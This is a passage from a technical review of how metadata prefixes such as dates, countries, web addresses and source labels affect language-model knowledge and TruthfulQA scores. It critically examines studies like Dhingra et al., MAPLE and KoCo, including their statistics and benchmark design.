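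Some of the undated model's errors look like averaging over years. For 2019, it named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve, while the model with year prefixes correctly named Jerome Powell. But when asked about the British government in 2011, it answered Theresa May instead of David Cameron. The original T5 was already trained on web text collected in April 2019, when May was in office, and this text might have outweighed the evenly sampled news.

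Larger models gained more from year prefixes on TempLAMA. The prefixes made no real difference at 110 million parameters (20.5 with them, 20.7 without), but added 1.6 points at 770 million and 2.1 points at 11 billion. The gain hardly carried over to CronQuestions, a separate set of questions about time. After further training on that set, the largest model answered 5.8% of the questions exactly right with year prefixes and 5.7% without.

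### Years after the training data ends

Dhingra and colleagues also looked at how performance declined in 2019 and 2020, because people keep using a model after its training data ends. Perplexity on news rose from 11.3 to 13.6 for the model with year prefixes, from 11.7 to 14.4 for the model without them, and from 13.6 to 23.3 for the separate yearly models, with the 2018 model used for later years. None of the models could predict the TempLAMA facts that changed after 2018, and the year prefix only made a model better at keeping the answers that were still correct.

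A model can't know who will hold an office in ten years, but it should be less sure of that than of where a landmark will be. The researchers wrote 86 statements about the future, such as "In 2022, the Space Needle will be in" and "In 2022, the NBA All-Star Game will be in". Every answer was a large American city or a country, so for a statement $x$ about year $t$ they could measure uncertainty over a fixed list of places $y$ using entropy:

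$$H(t)=-\sum_{y}p(y\mid x,t)\log p(y\mid x,t)$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one place, and highest when it considers every place equally likely.

Both the undated model and the one with year prefixes were most uncertain about facts that change often and least uncertain about landmarks. With year prefixes, uncertainty about stable facts, such as the Space Needle's location, stayed nearly flat until 2022 and then began to rise, although these facts are no more likely to change in 2029 than in 2021.

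The test shows only that the model's uncertainty follows a sensible pattern. Dhingra and colleagues call this better calibration, but calibration normally means that confidence matches accuracy, and they didn't compare these predictions with what happened. The undated model showed much of the same pattern when the statement itself named the year, so a date in the prompt can have some effect even without dates in training. *KoCo* addresses the same problem more directly by labeling documents with how long their information is likely to stay valid.

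Updating a model may be the most practical use of year prefixes. The researchers trained the finished models for up to 50,000 more steps on a mixture of articles from 2019 and earlier years. The undated model learned about 2019 but became worse at 2010 to 2018. The model with year prefixes lost very little as long as no more than 60% of the mixture came from 2019. When half the mixture came from 2019, it matched a model retrained for 300,000 steps after only 10,000 extra steps. This is probably because "year: 2019" and "year: 2014" are different inputs, so learning the new answer needn't overwrite the old one.

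### The cost of dating documents

News articles usually have a publication date in their web address or page code. This date does not always match the facts in the article, because journalists also write about past and future events. Only 3.9% of the news sentences mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018. The prefix gives the other 96% an approximate date, and the gains suggest it is accurate enough to be useful.

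Dating the rest of the web is much harder because many pages have no reliable date, and the effort may not be worthwhile. A large corpus also contains plenty of text whose date is clear, including news articles with the date in their URLs, from which a model can learn what text from each period looks like. Users can already put a date in a prompt, as *CTRL* showed in 2019 with invented CNN URLs, so date labels would only improve an existing ability. It seems sensible to include dates for Wikipedia, social media posts and academic papers, where adding them takes almost no effort, and much less sensible to have experts work out dates for ordinary web pages.

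Common Crawl records when it collected each page, but a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s. The collection date is only the latest date the text could have appeared, so it is a poor guide to when a fact was true. It is still a good way to keep text written after a chosen cutoff out of a training set.

### Models without later text

Several research groups have split the training data by collection date instead of labelling each document with its date. Much of this work comes from finance. An economist who tests a forecasting method on the events of 2015 can't learn much from a model trained on text about 2016, a problem known as lookahead bias.

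In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens of educational web text collected by its cutoff. A modern model wrote the questions and answers used to turn these models into assistants, which could have let in later knowledge. The researchers therefore allowed only words from a source document of the right year, plus a fixed list of connecting words. Perplexity on company news began to rise around each model's cutoff, as expected if the model had seen nothing later.

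A cutoff prevents a model from using later facts, but it doesn't prevent the model from making things up. When Yan and colleagues asked their 2024 model about Claude Code, a product released in February 2025, it invented an answer. Removing later text had made the product unknown to the model.

Asking an ordinary model to disregard its knowledge of later events is less reliable than a cutoff. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, cite earlier work in which models recalled economic figures despite instructions to respect a historical boundary. In their own test, they gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth was above 2% in that quarter. The score was the chance that a model ranked a randomly chosen strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing should give 0.5.

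Models that could not have known most of the outcomes still scored as high as 0.64, apparently because they associated certain periods with growth. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared seven modern models with a series of date-limited models, and six of the seven did better. A date in the prompt can evidently lead a model to recall what happened at that time, including what people learned only afterwards. The study covered too few quarters to show that this recall improved actual forecasts of growth.

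Date-limited models lose some performance because they can't learn from the text they exclude. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) limited this drop by training models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with a checkpoint for each month from 2013 to 2024. These models performed nearly as well as ordinary models of similar size but remained behind on several tests.

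Text also changes after a model's training cutoff. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that web corpora shift steadily in length, grammar and subject matter. Models trained on earlier text and tested on later text did worse than models trained on later text and tested on earlier text. Dhingra and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry in their yearly models.

### Combining models from different periods

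Separate models needn't work alone. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six models with 480 million parameters each on two-year slices of web text from 2013 to 2024. For a question about year $t_q$, their system leaves out every model trained on later slices and averages the predictions of the rest:

$$p(x_i\mid x_{<i})=\sum_{k\le t_q}w_k(x)\;p_k(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction of the model for slice $k$, and the weights $w_k$ sum to one. This has the same form as the average over hidden sources, except that sources later than the given date get a weight of exactly zero. A year prefix encourages a model to discount later text but doesn't guarantee that the text has no influence.

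The researchers also built a test of 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose answers change over time. They labelled the wrong options as true in the past, true in the future or irrelevant. In the abstract, they report up to 15% fewer errors from future knowledge. Elsewhere they apply the 15% to all answers from the wrong period, and in the detailed discussion they credit the method mainly with fewer past and irrelevant answers, so the figure is weak evidence about future knowledge in particular. Faro and colleagues also report accuracy about 3% higher than ordinary 3-billion-parameter models, which were given the year in the question.

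The averaged models did worse on general tests. A single model trained on all the text averaged 52.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for the best combination, a loss the researchers give as 5.6%. Each small model was trained on between 9 and 25 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The slices were based on collection dates, so each also contained older pages, which probably made the models more alike.

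### Training in order and predicting the date

A model can also learn about time from the order of its training data, which developers normally shuffle. Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) compared 6-billion-parameter models trained on Common Crawl snapshots from oldest to newest with models trained on shuffled data, in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. On more than 7,000 questions about dated facts, the models trained in order had more recent knowledge and matched facts to periods more precisely. Their general language ability was about the same.

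The models trained on shuffled data were most accurate about older periods, possibly because older facts had appeared in more snapshots. Training in chronological order needs no labels and discards no data, so it is an attractive alternative to year prefixes when the aim is an up-to-date model. However, it gives users no direct way to ask for an earlier year.

Another option is to train the model to predict the date as well as use it. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, built TLM-1, which learns to fill in missing words and to classify when a document appeared. Its internal representations of dates form a curve in chronological order, although the date labels were separate tokens with no built-in order. Learning $p(x\mid t)$ and $p(t\mid x)$ together trains a model both to use a date and to infer one, and training with labels seems to weaken the second skill.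 The reported results concern changes in word meaning and social trends in American English, so they don't show whether this approach gives more accurate answers.

### Stating the year only in the prompt

Many developers put the current year in a trained assistant's system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this may change only the model's answers about the date.

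They measured a model's current year in two ways. The first was to ask for it. The second used openings of the form "In 1960 there". If "was" or "were" is the most likely continuation, the model is treating 1960 as past. The implied year is the first year for which present and future forms become more likely than past ones:

$$\hat{y}=\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past})<p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}$$

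In the main experiment, the researchers trained OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions while its system prompt named the current year. They then tested it with each year from 1900 to 2250 in the prompt. The model named the year correctly 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time. Without this training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

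The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, regardless of the prompt. A model told that it was 2017 would output that year when asked, but would still treat 2018 as past.

| Model | Declared year matches the prompt | Implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6% | 31.1% |
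| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

The 1.7% figure isn't typical of every model, but even the best result in the study was only a little over half. The test counts a match only if the year is exactly right, so it misses smaller shifts in the right direction.

The implied year and the declared year seem to have different origins. In 13 models without post-training, the implied year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. In the smaller OLMo 2, it moved from 2021 to 2023 when pre-training switched to a newer mixture of text. The declared year became consistent only after instruction training, and it was largely determined by the years mentioned in the instruction data. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in that data, the implied year reached the target in only one of eight models.

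A date added only at inference may therefore leave much of what the model learned about time in pre-training unchanged. This supports adding dates earlier, although the study didn't test a model pre-trained with date prefixes. Results on verb tense also may not carry over to factual knowledge. The undated T5 model adjusted its uncertainty when a question named a year, so naming the relevant period in the question may work better than telling a model to pretend it is a different year.

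### The same question in two countries

Mukherjee and colleagues studied place, and their central comparison gives the same information in the prompt to models trained with and without metadata. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier date experiments. They trained a family of models called MAPLE from scratch on English-language news, putting each article's web address, country and continent before its text. They trained control models on the same articles without this metadata, using the same architecture and the same 41.9 billion tokens.

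The LocalNewsQA test has 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries. Of these, 17,000 name the country. The other 1,700 leave it out, and each is paired with a second country where the answer is different. One question asks which department people usually cite for census figures. The answer is the Department of Census and Statistics in Sri Lanka and the Office of the Registrar General and Census Commissioner in India.

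A language model wrote the candidate questions, and the researchers kept those whose answers they could support with web sources. Three people then checked a sample of 100 and accepted 96 by majority vote. All four rejected questions were among the 50 that left out the country, and for at least three of the four, the answer didn't really depend on the country.

Accuracy alone can be misleading here, since a model that always gives the Indian answer will be right whenever the question is about India. The paired measure asks the question twice, once for the target country $\ell_t$ and once for the contrast country $\ell_c$. Let $a_t$ and $a_c$ be the two correct answers and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The model's preference given country $\ell$ is

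$$m(\ell)=\frac{\log p(a_t\mid q,\ell)}{|a_t|}-\frac{\log p(a_c\mid q,\ell)}{|a_c|}$$

The model switches correctly if $m(\ell_t)>0$ and $m(\ell_c)<0$, meaning that it ranks the right answer above the other one for each country. A model that ignores the country can't do this, because its ranking stays the same.

The table gives the share of pairs on which each model switched correctly. All four models had the country in the prompt.

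| Parameters | Trained without metadata | Trained with metadata | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.04% | 7.78% | 1.74 points |
| 3 billion | 21.36% | 24.13% | 2.77 points |

Training with metadata helped at both sizes, but only by about 30 and 47 pairs out of 1,700. Each figure averages over five orderings of the answer options but comes from a single training run, so another run might give a somewhat different gap. The rates are also low, and a model choosing at random between the two answers each time would switch correctly on 25% of pairs. Counting switches in the wrong direction too would show how much of the measured switching is noise.

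Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with model size, which is true in percentage points, but the gain relative to the control model falls from 29% to 13%. The prompts also differed between sizes. Those for the larger models included an explicit instruction to answer for the named country and "not a different country", while those for the smaller models only stated that the question was about that country. Some of the large rise in switching between 1 and 3 billion parameters may come from this difference in wording.

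### How much the prompt does by itself

The paper also reports much larger accuracy gains on questions that leave out the country: 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 points at 3 billion. These figures compare models that had metadata in both training and the prompt with control models that had it in neither, so they include the effect of telling the model which country the question is about.

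That effect can be large on its own. The researchers ran the same test on ordinary open models, with and without the country in the prompt. The next table gives the results in percentage points. The MAPLE rows show the combined effect of metadata in training and in the prompt, and the other rows show the effect of the prompt alone.

| Model | Accuracy, country left out | Accuracy, country in the question | Correct switching |
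|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE, 1 billion | +6.7 | +0.9 | +8.2 |
| MAPLE, 3 billion | +9.2 | +2.1 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +5.2 | −1.6 | +16.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | +8.8 | −3.7 | +25.3 |

Qwen 2.5 gained about as much from the prompt alone as MAPLE did from the prompt and training together. Qwen was trained on far more text than MAPLE, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model with enough ordinary training can learn to use a stated country without special labels.

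When the question named the country, adding lines of metadata made the two ordinary models less accurate. MAPLE did not lose accuracy, perhaps because it had seen the format in training. The small gains in this column confirm that metadata adds little when users say which country they mean.

The 3-billion-parameter MAPLE model gained 13.5 points on BLEnD, a test of knowledge about everyday life in different countries, and 8.4 points on a test of national opinions. The same caution applies to these gains, because they also combine the effects of training and prompting. Adding metadata to the prompt helped ordinary models on some of these tests and hurt them on others.

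### Addresses, missing regions and wrong labels

Mukherjee and colleagues trained more 1-billion-parameter models with only some of the metadata fields to find out which ones mattered. The web address alone lowered perplexity almost as much as all three fields together. The country or continent alone helped less, and adding either to the address made little difference. About 43% of the addresses contain a country code, usually in an ending such as ".uk", but only 2% contain any sign of the continent.

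The address may have another advantage, unrelated to place, because it often contains words from the headline. The experiments of Fan and colleagues suggested that this can make a text easier to predict with little benefit to test scores. The comparison between fields used perplexity, so it doesn't show that an address is better than a country name for choosing the right local answer.

The comparison of the models' internal activity is also inconclusive. Probes identified an article's country with 89.5% accuracy from the model trained with addresses and 52.0% from the control. But the model trained with addresses had just received the article's address, while the control had received only the title. A fairer test would give both models the same text.

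Metadata labels can't make up for missing training data. The researchers trained models on three of the four continents and tested them on the fourth, and perplexity rose on the missing continent with or without metadata. Leaving out America did the least harm, possibly because the remaining articles covered similar topics. The training countries don't include Australia or Japan, so MAPLE probably had little chance to learn when the school year starts there, even though this is the kind of question that motivated the study.

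A model that relies on metadata also needs that metadata to be correct. When Mukherjee and colleagues corrupted the metadata for a growing share of the test questions, the accuracy of models that used it fell steadily, while models working without metadata were hardly affected. A product that guessed a user's country from their internet connection could therefore give a traveller the wrong local answer.

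Leaving the labels out also hurts performance. The researchers trained another pair of 1-billion-parameter models with a different architecture. On articles with metadata, the model trained with it had a perplexity of 9.33, compared with 9.85 for the control. On articles without metadata, its perplexity was 10.45, compared with 9.97 for the control. MeCo addresses this weakness with a cooldown on bare text, a stage that MAPLE did not have.

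### After instruction training

Mukherjee and colleagues also turned the models into simple assistants by training a small number of added weights on a public set of instructions, leaving the original weights unchanged. For the models trained with metadata, they kept the same format by putting an invented web address and a matching country before each instruction.

The 3-billion-parameter assistant was 10.1 points more accurate on questions that left out the country than controls that had no metadata at any stage. That lead was slightly larger than before instruction training, but its lead in switching fell from 25.1 to 13.6 points. At 1 billion parameters, the lead in accuracy fell from 6.7 to 4.4 points, and the lead in switching fell from 8.2 to 6.5.

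A model can thus still respond to metadata after light post-training, at least when that training keeps using the labels. These comparisons don't separate the effect of pre-training from that of the prompt or the labelled instructions. Commercial post-training is far more extensive and seldom puts a web address before each request, so the effect could be weaker in a commercial assistant.

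## Asking for a reliable source: the evidence on truthfulness

If users can choose the source a model imitates, they might get truer answers by asking for a reliable one. *KoCo*, which Li and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, makes this claim most directly. Its main evidence is that a prefix naming an official FAQ raised a small model's score on TruthfulQA from 36.61 to 40.39. The rise is probably too large to be due to chance. But the experiment doesn't show that training with labels caused it, and TruthfulQA scores are hard to interpret for models this small.

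### Three labels for each document

KoCo stands for "knowledge coordinate conditioning", and its coordinates are three labels.

| Label | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Source | where the document comes from | academic, publication, government, organisation, industry, media, community, personal, codebase, other |
| Content | what kind of text it is | instruction, textbook, reference, data, news, opinion, discussion, review, non-fiction narrative, fiction, other |
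| Stability | how long its information stays valid | ephemeral (stock prices), decaying (software manuals), long-term (history), evergreen (mathematics) |

The tagger that assigns them is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A tagged document could look like this (the sentence is only an illustration):

```
Source: Academic; Content: Reference; Stability: Evergreen

The force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration.
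```

The real tags may also contain web addresses and topics. The tagger is instructed to give the web domain and field of knowledge, and the sample tag in its instructions, for a passage on Newton's second law, includes both physics.stackexchange.com and "Basic Physics". Li and colleagues describe the labels as independent of topic, but if the real tags followed this sample, some of KoCo's benefit could come from addresses and topics.

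None of the labels records whether a document is true. A model would have to learn from the rest of its training text that, for example, government reference pages are right more often than personal opinion pieces. The labels are also imperfect. On 1,000 documents, the tagger agreed with larger commercial models on 81.8% of source labels, 82.6% of content labels and 75.5% of stability labels. If the disagreements were independent, all three labels would match for about half of the documents.

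For the main experiment, Li and colleagues took the finished 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model, which had been trained with web addresses, and continued pre-training it on 8 billion tokens of DCLM, one twentieth as much text as it had already seen. They placed the labels before each document and computed the loss only on the document. They also continued pre-training two comparison models without labels, one on the same text and one on documents that a quality classifier had ranked in the top half.

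Without any prefix at test time, KoCo averaged 53.5 on ten tests. The original MeCo model and the model trained on selected documents both averaged 52.4, and the model trained on the same text without labels averaged 51.6. On TruthfulQA, KoCo scored 36.61 and MeCo 36.33, so the labels alone made almost no difference there. The claim about hallucination depends on the results with a prefix.

### How TruthfulQA produces a score

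Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA's questions to elicit false answers from GPT-3. They discarded questions that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The questions include where fortune cookies originated and what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Each comes with lists of true and false answers. The benchmark therefore measures imitative falsehoods and provides little evidence about fabrication.

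Researchers score the test in three main ways. In the original version, the model writes an answer and a person judges it. In MC1, as *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes it, there are four or five options and only one is true. The model gets a point if it gives that option the highest probability. MC2 uses all the listed true answers $T$ and false answers $F$ to a question $q$, and measures the share of probability that goes to the true ones:

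$$\mathrm{MC2}(q)=\frac{\sum_{a\in T}p(a\mid q)}{\sum_{a\in T}p(a\mid q)+\sum_{a\in F}p(a\mid q)}$$

The final score is the average over all 817 questions.

Li and colleagues don't name the version they used, but it was probably MC2. An MC1 score is the percentage of 817 questions answered correctly, so 299 correct answers would give 36.60 and 300 would give 36.72. Their score of 36.61 therefore can't be an MC1 score. The size of their scores also fits MC2. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) lists 24.6 on MC1 and 37.8 on MC2 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Tulu 3* (2024) also used MC2, and its developers released their tests as part of OLMES, the evaluation suite that Li and colleagues used.

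So 40.39 isn't the percentage of questions the model got right. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true answers to the mirror question have a combined probability of 0.006 and the one false answer, seven years of bad luck, has 0.012. The score for that question is $0.006/0.018=0.33$. If a prefix lowers the false answer's probability to 0.009, the score rises to 0.40, but the superstition is still the most likely answer.

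MC2 also excludes any answer outside the two lists, and the model doesn't write an answer itself. Li and colleagues' abstract nevertheless refers to hallucination "in generated outputs", which this test can't measure.

Prompts also differ between papers, so scores are not always comparable even when they are calculated with the same formula. Lin and colleagues intended the test for models that see no examples from it, and suspected that adding some would overstate truthfulness. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) describes six solved examples as the usual set-up for MC2, while Li and colleagues report using five.

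### Changing only the prefix

Li and colleagues tested the KoCo model with five prefixes and without one. The weights were the same each time.

| What the prefix describes | TruthfulQA | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A personal opinion on x.com | 34.75 | −1.86 |
| An opinion from the 4chan community | 35.07 | −1.54 |
| A Reddit discussion | 35.35 | −1.26 |
| Nothing (no prefix) | 36.61 | |
| Official documentation, with "academic" as the source | 37.89 | +1.28 |
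| An official FAQ, with "publication" as the source | 40.39 | +3.78 |

All three social media prefixes lowered the score, and both official ones raised it. This is what one would expect if the model had learned how source type relates to factual reliability, as Li and colleagues conclude. The social media prefixes also described the information as ephemeral, while the official ones described it as instructional and long-term.

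However, most of the improvement comes from the FAQ prefix. The official documentation prefix added only 1.28 points, about a third as much. The two prefixes have the same content and stability labels, so the 2.5-point difference came from changing one supposedly reliable source to another.

As with the Fact Monster prefix, the question-and-answer format may matter more than the source's reliability, although here five solved examples already show the model that format. Many FAQs are also written to correct misunderstandings. The effect of the source is hard to isolate because the social media prefixes also differ from the official ones in content and stability.

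The most important missing comparison is with an ordinary model given the same FAQ prefix. Li and colleagues had such a model, trained further on the same text without labels, but they don't report its score with a prefix. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the 3.78-point gain depends on KoCo's training.

Gao and colleagues did make this comparison with web addresses. When they put the invented address www.factcheckfun.com before the questions, their standard model's score rose from 35.2 to 37.1 and MeCo's from 38.5 to 40.1. The standard model gained slightly more, although it had never trained with address prefixes. A model can evidently learn from ordinary text what a fact-checking site is like, and the same may be true of an official FAQ.

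Li and colleagues also tested the released MeCo model with its own prefixes, and its TruthfulQA score fell slightly, from 36.33 to 36.09. Their score without a prefix is 2.2 points below the 38.5 that Gao and colleagues reported, though the two groups' results for the model differ by no more than 0.4 points on the six other tests that both ran. The groups must have run or scored TruthfulQA differently, and this changed the result by more than half as much as the FAQ prefix did.

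### Sampling error and the choice of prefix

With only 817 questions, some of the difference between two scores could be luck. For a score that averages values between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/817}\approx0.017$, or 1.7 points, when the average is near 0.4. But the model answered the same questions with and without the prefix, so the better calculation uses the change on each question. If these changes have standard deviation $s_d$, the standard error of the gain is

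$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{817}}$$

Li and colleagues don't report scores for individual questions, so $s_d$ is unknown. A plausible value of 0.2 would give a standard error of 0.7 points and a 95% margin of about 1.4. The FAQ gain of 3.78 points would fall within the margin only if $s_d$ exceeded 0.55, which would mean that the prefix caused very large swings in both directions on many questions. The FAQ gain is therefore probably more than sampling error. The 1.28-point gain from official documentation might not be, and we can learn almost nothing from the 0.28-point difference between KoCo and MeCo without prefixes.

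The calculation assumes that the researchers chose the prefix before they saw any results. Gao and colleagues say they chose their addresses without trial and error. Li and colleagues say they designed a prefix to suit each test, but they don't say whether they tried others first.

Some of the researchers' prefixes are hard to explain as guesses made in advance. For COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, they list a "knowledge base" called stackenfm.com with ephemeral information. For Social IQA, a test about social situations, the appendix lists official technical documentation, while the main text describes a media discussion. The prefixes for LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, also differ between the text and the appendix. This could be careless reporting, or the researchers may have tried several prefixes and kept the best.

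Trying many prefixes would not by itself explain the whole gain. With a standard error of 0.7 points, the best of ten prefixes with no real effect would gain about 1.1 points on average. But the gap between the FAQ and the documentation suggests that a prefix's wording has a real effect, so picking the best wording would exaggerate the gain a user should expect from naming a reliable source. The researchers could check this by choosing a prefix on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half.

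### Training with metadata but testing without it

Gao and colleagues' results look like separate support for the idea that metadata makes a model more truthful. In their main experiment, with no web address in the prompt, the standard model scored 35.2 on TruthfulQA and MeCo scored 38.5. MeCo also led by at least two points at every checkpoint from 32 billion tokens onward. Repeating the last tenth of the standard run on other data gave scores between 34.7 and 35.5, so the choice of text near the end of training is unlikely to explain the 3.3-point lead.

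But other changes to training had almost the same effect. Standard models trained on better-filtered text or on 50% more text both scored 37.8. The lead also disappeared at other model sizes.

| Parameters | Corpus | Standard | MeCo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 | −1.3 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 | +3.3 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 | −1.7 |
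| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 | +2.2 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 | +7.5 |

MeCo did better on all three corpora at 1.6 billion parameters and worse at every other size. Across the four sizes trained on DCLM, the average difference is practically zero. There is no obvious reason why web addresses should make only 1.6-billion-parameter models more truthful, so the consistent gain at that size may be due more to the test than to the method.

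*KoCo*'s ablation, in which Li and colleagues removed one label at a time, is no more encouraging. Without the stability label, the TruthfulQA score rose from 36.61 to 37.87, again with no prefix at test time. This 1.26-point gain is more than four times KoCo's advantage over MeCo. Removing the source label gave 36.32, and removing the content label gave 36.10. The stability label should help most in separating settled facts from passing opinion, so one would expect the score to fall without it. The average over all ten tests, from which Li and colleagues conclude that each label contributes, varied only between 53.32 and 53.48.

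### Scores that fall as models learn

Li and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, with and without their labels. These models had no earlier training with web addresses and were tested without a prefix. The table gives the final TruthfulQA scores beside the average of the other nine tests.

| Parameters | Tokens (billions) | Other nine, standard | Other nine, KoCo | TruthfulQA, standard | TruthfulQA, KoCo |
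|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 8 | 35.8 | 35.7 | 43.42 | 48.28 |
| 600 million | 8 | 34.1 | 36.2 | 49.57 | 43.54 |
| 300 million | 24 | 37.8 | 41.0 | 41.63 | 39.52 |

KoCo leads on TruthfulQA in the first of three comparisons and trails in the other two. In each comparison, the model that did better on the other tests did worse on TruthfulQA, although in the first the difference on the other tests is tiny. TruthfulQA also distorts the average in the first comparison, where it accounts for all of KoCo's 0.4-point lead across ten tests.

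The pattern makes sense if a high score means that a small model hasn't learned much yet. After 0.8 billion tokens, all the 8-billion-token runs scored between 48 and 51. A model at that stage has learned little about what people say about mirrors or fortune cookies. Its probabilities probably depend on features such as answer length, and the lists of true and false answers each get about half the total probability. As the model trains on more of the web, it learns popular misconceptions and its score falls. In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, the standard model's score fell from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 after 160 billion.

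The clearest example is the model that Gao and colleagues trained with web addresses and no cooldown. It did badly on most tests without addresses, but scored 41.0 on TruthfulQA, higher than the 40.39 that the 1.6-billion-parameter KoCo model reached with the FAQ prefix, though the two groups' scores aren't fully comparable.

The scores also depend heavily on the run. At 300 million parameters, KoCo was about 4 points ahead of standard training after roughly 6 billion tokens of the 8-billion-token run, but almost 7 points behind after 6 billion tokens of the 24-billion-token run. The longer run may have used a different learning-rate schedule, but a test whose results reverse like this is a poor guide to which training method produces a more truthful model.

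KoCo's lower scores are therefore not good evidence that its labels make a model less truthful, and its one higher score isn't evidence that they help. Among larger models, the trend between size and score seems to have reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that recent base models, which have had no post-training, tend to score higher as they get bigger. A model could thus improve its score either by learning less about misconceptions or by learning enough to reject them.

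Comparing prefixes on one model avoids part of this problem because the model has learned the same amount in each case. But a prefix that disrupted the model's answers could also push its score back towards 50. This seems unlikely to explain the FAQ result, since the same prefix raised the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 25.54 to 27.50. A meaningless prefix of the same length would be a useful control.

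The wording of the answers is a further concern. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. One trick is to pick the option least like the others. A model scored with MC2 can't do this, because it never sees the options together. But many of the true answers are cautious corrections, such as "Nothing in particular happens", and an FAQ prefix might make the model favour that tone whatever the question.

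The benchmark's creators now recommend a version that gives each question one true and one false answer of similar form and length. They found that models did about equally well on both versions, and concluded that past scores were probably still valid. Testing KoCo on the newer version would help show whether the FAQ prefix favours true answers or merely ones that sound like an FAQ.

### Perplexity, clusters and a smaller tagger

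Li and colleagues support their explanation with three further experiments. The first is the earlier perplexity comparison, in which the KoCo model predicted unseen documents slightly better with correct labels than with random ones. This shows that the model learned what the labels mean, but not that it connects them with truth, because knowing that a page is a personal opinion piece helps to predict its false sentences as well as its true ones.

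The second experiment compared each model's internal activity on 20 lasting factual statements and 20 opinions, plotted along the two directions in which the activity varied most. The two types of statement formed separate groups for KoCo but overlapped for a standard model. The researchers suggest that this separation helps to reduce hallucination.

Forty statements is a small sample, and facts and opinions usually differ in vocabulary and tone. The standard model could also separate the two in a direction that the plot left out, despite the overlap shown. A more relevant test would compare true and false statements in the same encyclopedic style. "Fortune cookies originated in China" reads like a fact but is false, so a model that separates facts from opinions could still class it as a fact.

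The third experiment tested whether the model was indirectly learning from the tagger. Li and colleagues trained a much smaller tagger, BERT with 110 million parameters, on 50,000 labelled examples and used it to label the training text. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained with Qwen's labels, and both beat standard training. This makes it less likely that KoCo depends on a powerful tagger, which matters for how much compute it needs. The experiment didn't test whether a reliable-source prefix makes answers truer.

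The corpus may have limited what the model could learn about good sources. In a sample of 10,000 documents, media and community pages containing discussion or opinion were the most common, and academic and government pages were rare. The model was therefore trained on far fewer examples of the sources a user would want to request.

### Tests on freely written text

Hallucination usually matters in text that a model writes itself, and scores for choosing among listed answers may not carry over to such text. In their original experiments, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 several prompts and had people judge its answers. The results show that a prompt can improve truthfulness without making answers much more useful.

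| Prompt | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of a conspiracy theorist's answers | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary trivia questions and answers | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| A blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| A careful professor who may decline to answer | 58.1% | 21.4% |

The prompt told the professor to say "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and the scoring counts such replies as true. This prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers compared with a prompt of ordinary trivia, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only about three percentage points. A test of KoCo's prefixes on written answers would need both measures, because a prefix might make the model vaguer instead of better informed.

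The same experiment shows that an ordinary model responds strongly to who appears to be speaking. GPT-3's prompts had no metadata labels, but a description in plain English was enough to change its answers.

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) tested free text after training with a different kind of prefix, TopicPrefix, which puts the name of a Wikipedia page's subject before its sentences. A model learns little from "She won the prize twice" if it can't tell who "she" is, and the prefix supplies the name. It adds missing information about the content, not about how reliable the source is. Lee and colleagues also changed the training objective so that the model practised completing sentences.

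They then had models continue prompts and compared the results with Wikipedia. One measure, named-entity error, is the share of names, places, dates and similar items in the continuation that don't appear in the relevant article:

$$\mathrm{NE}_{\mathrm{ER}}=\frac{\text{entities missing from the article}}{\text{all entities in the continuation}}$$

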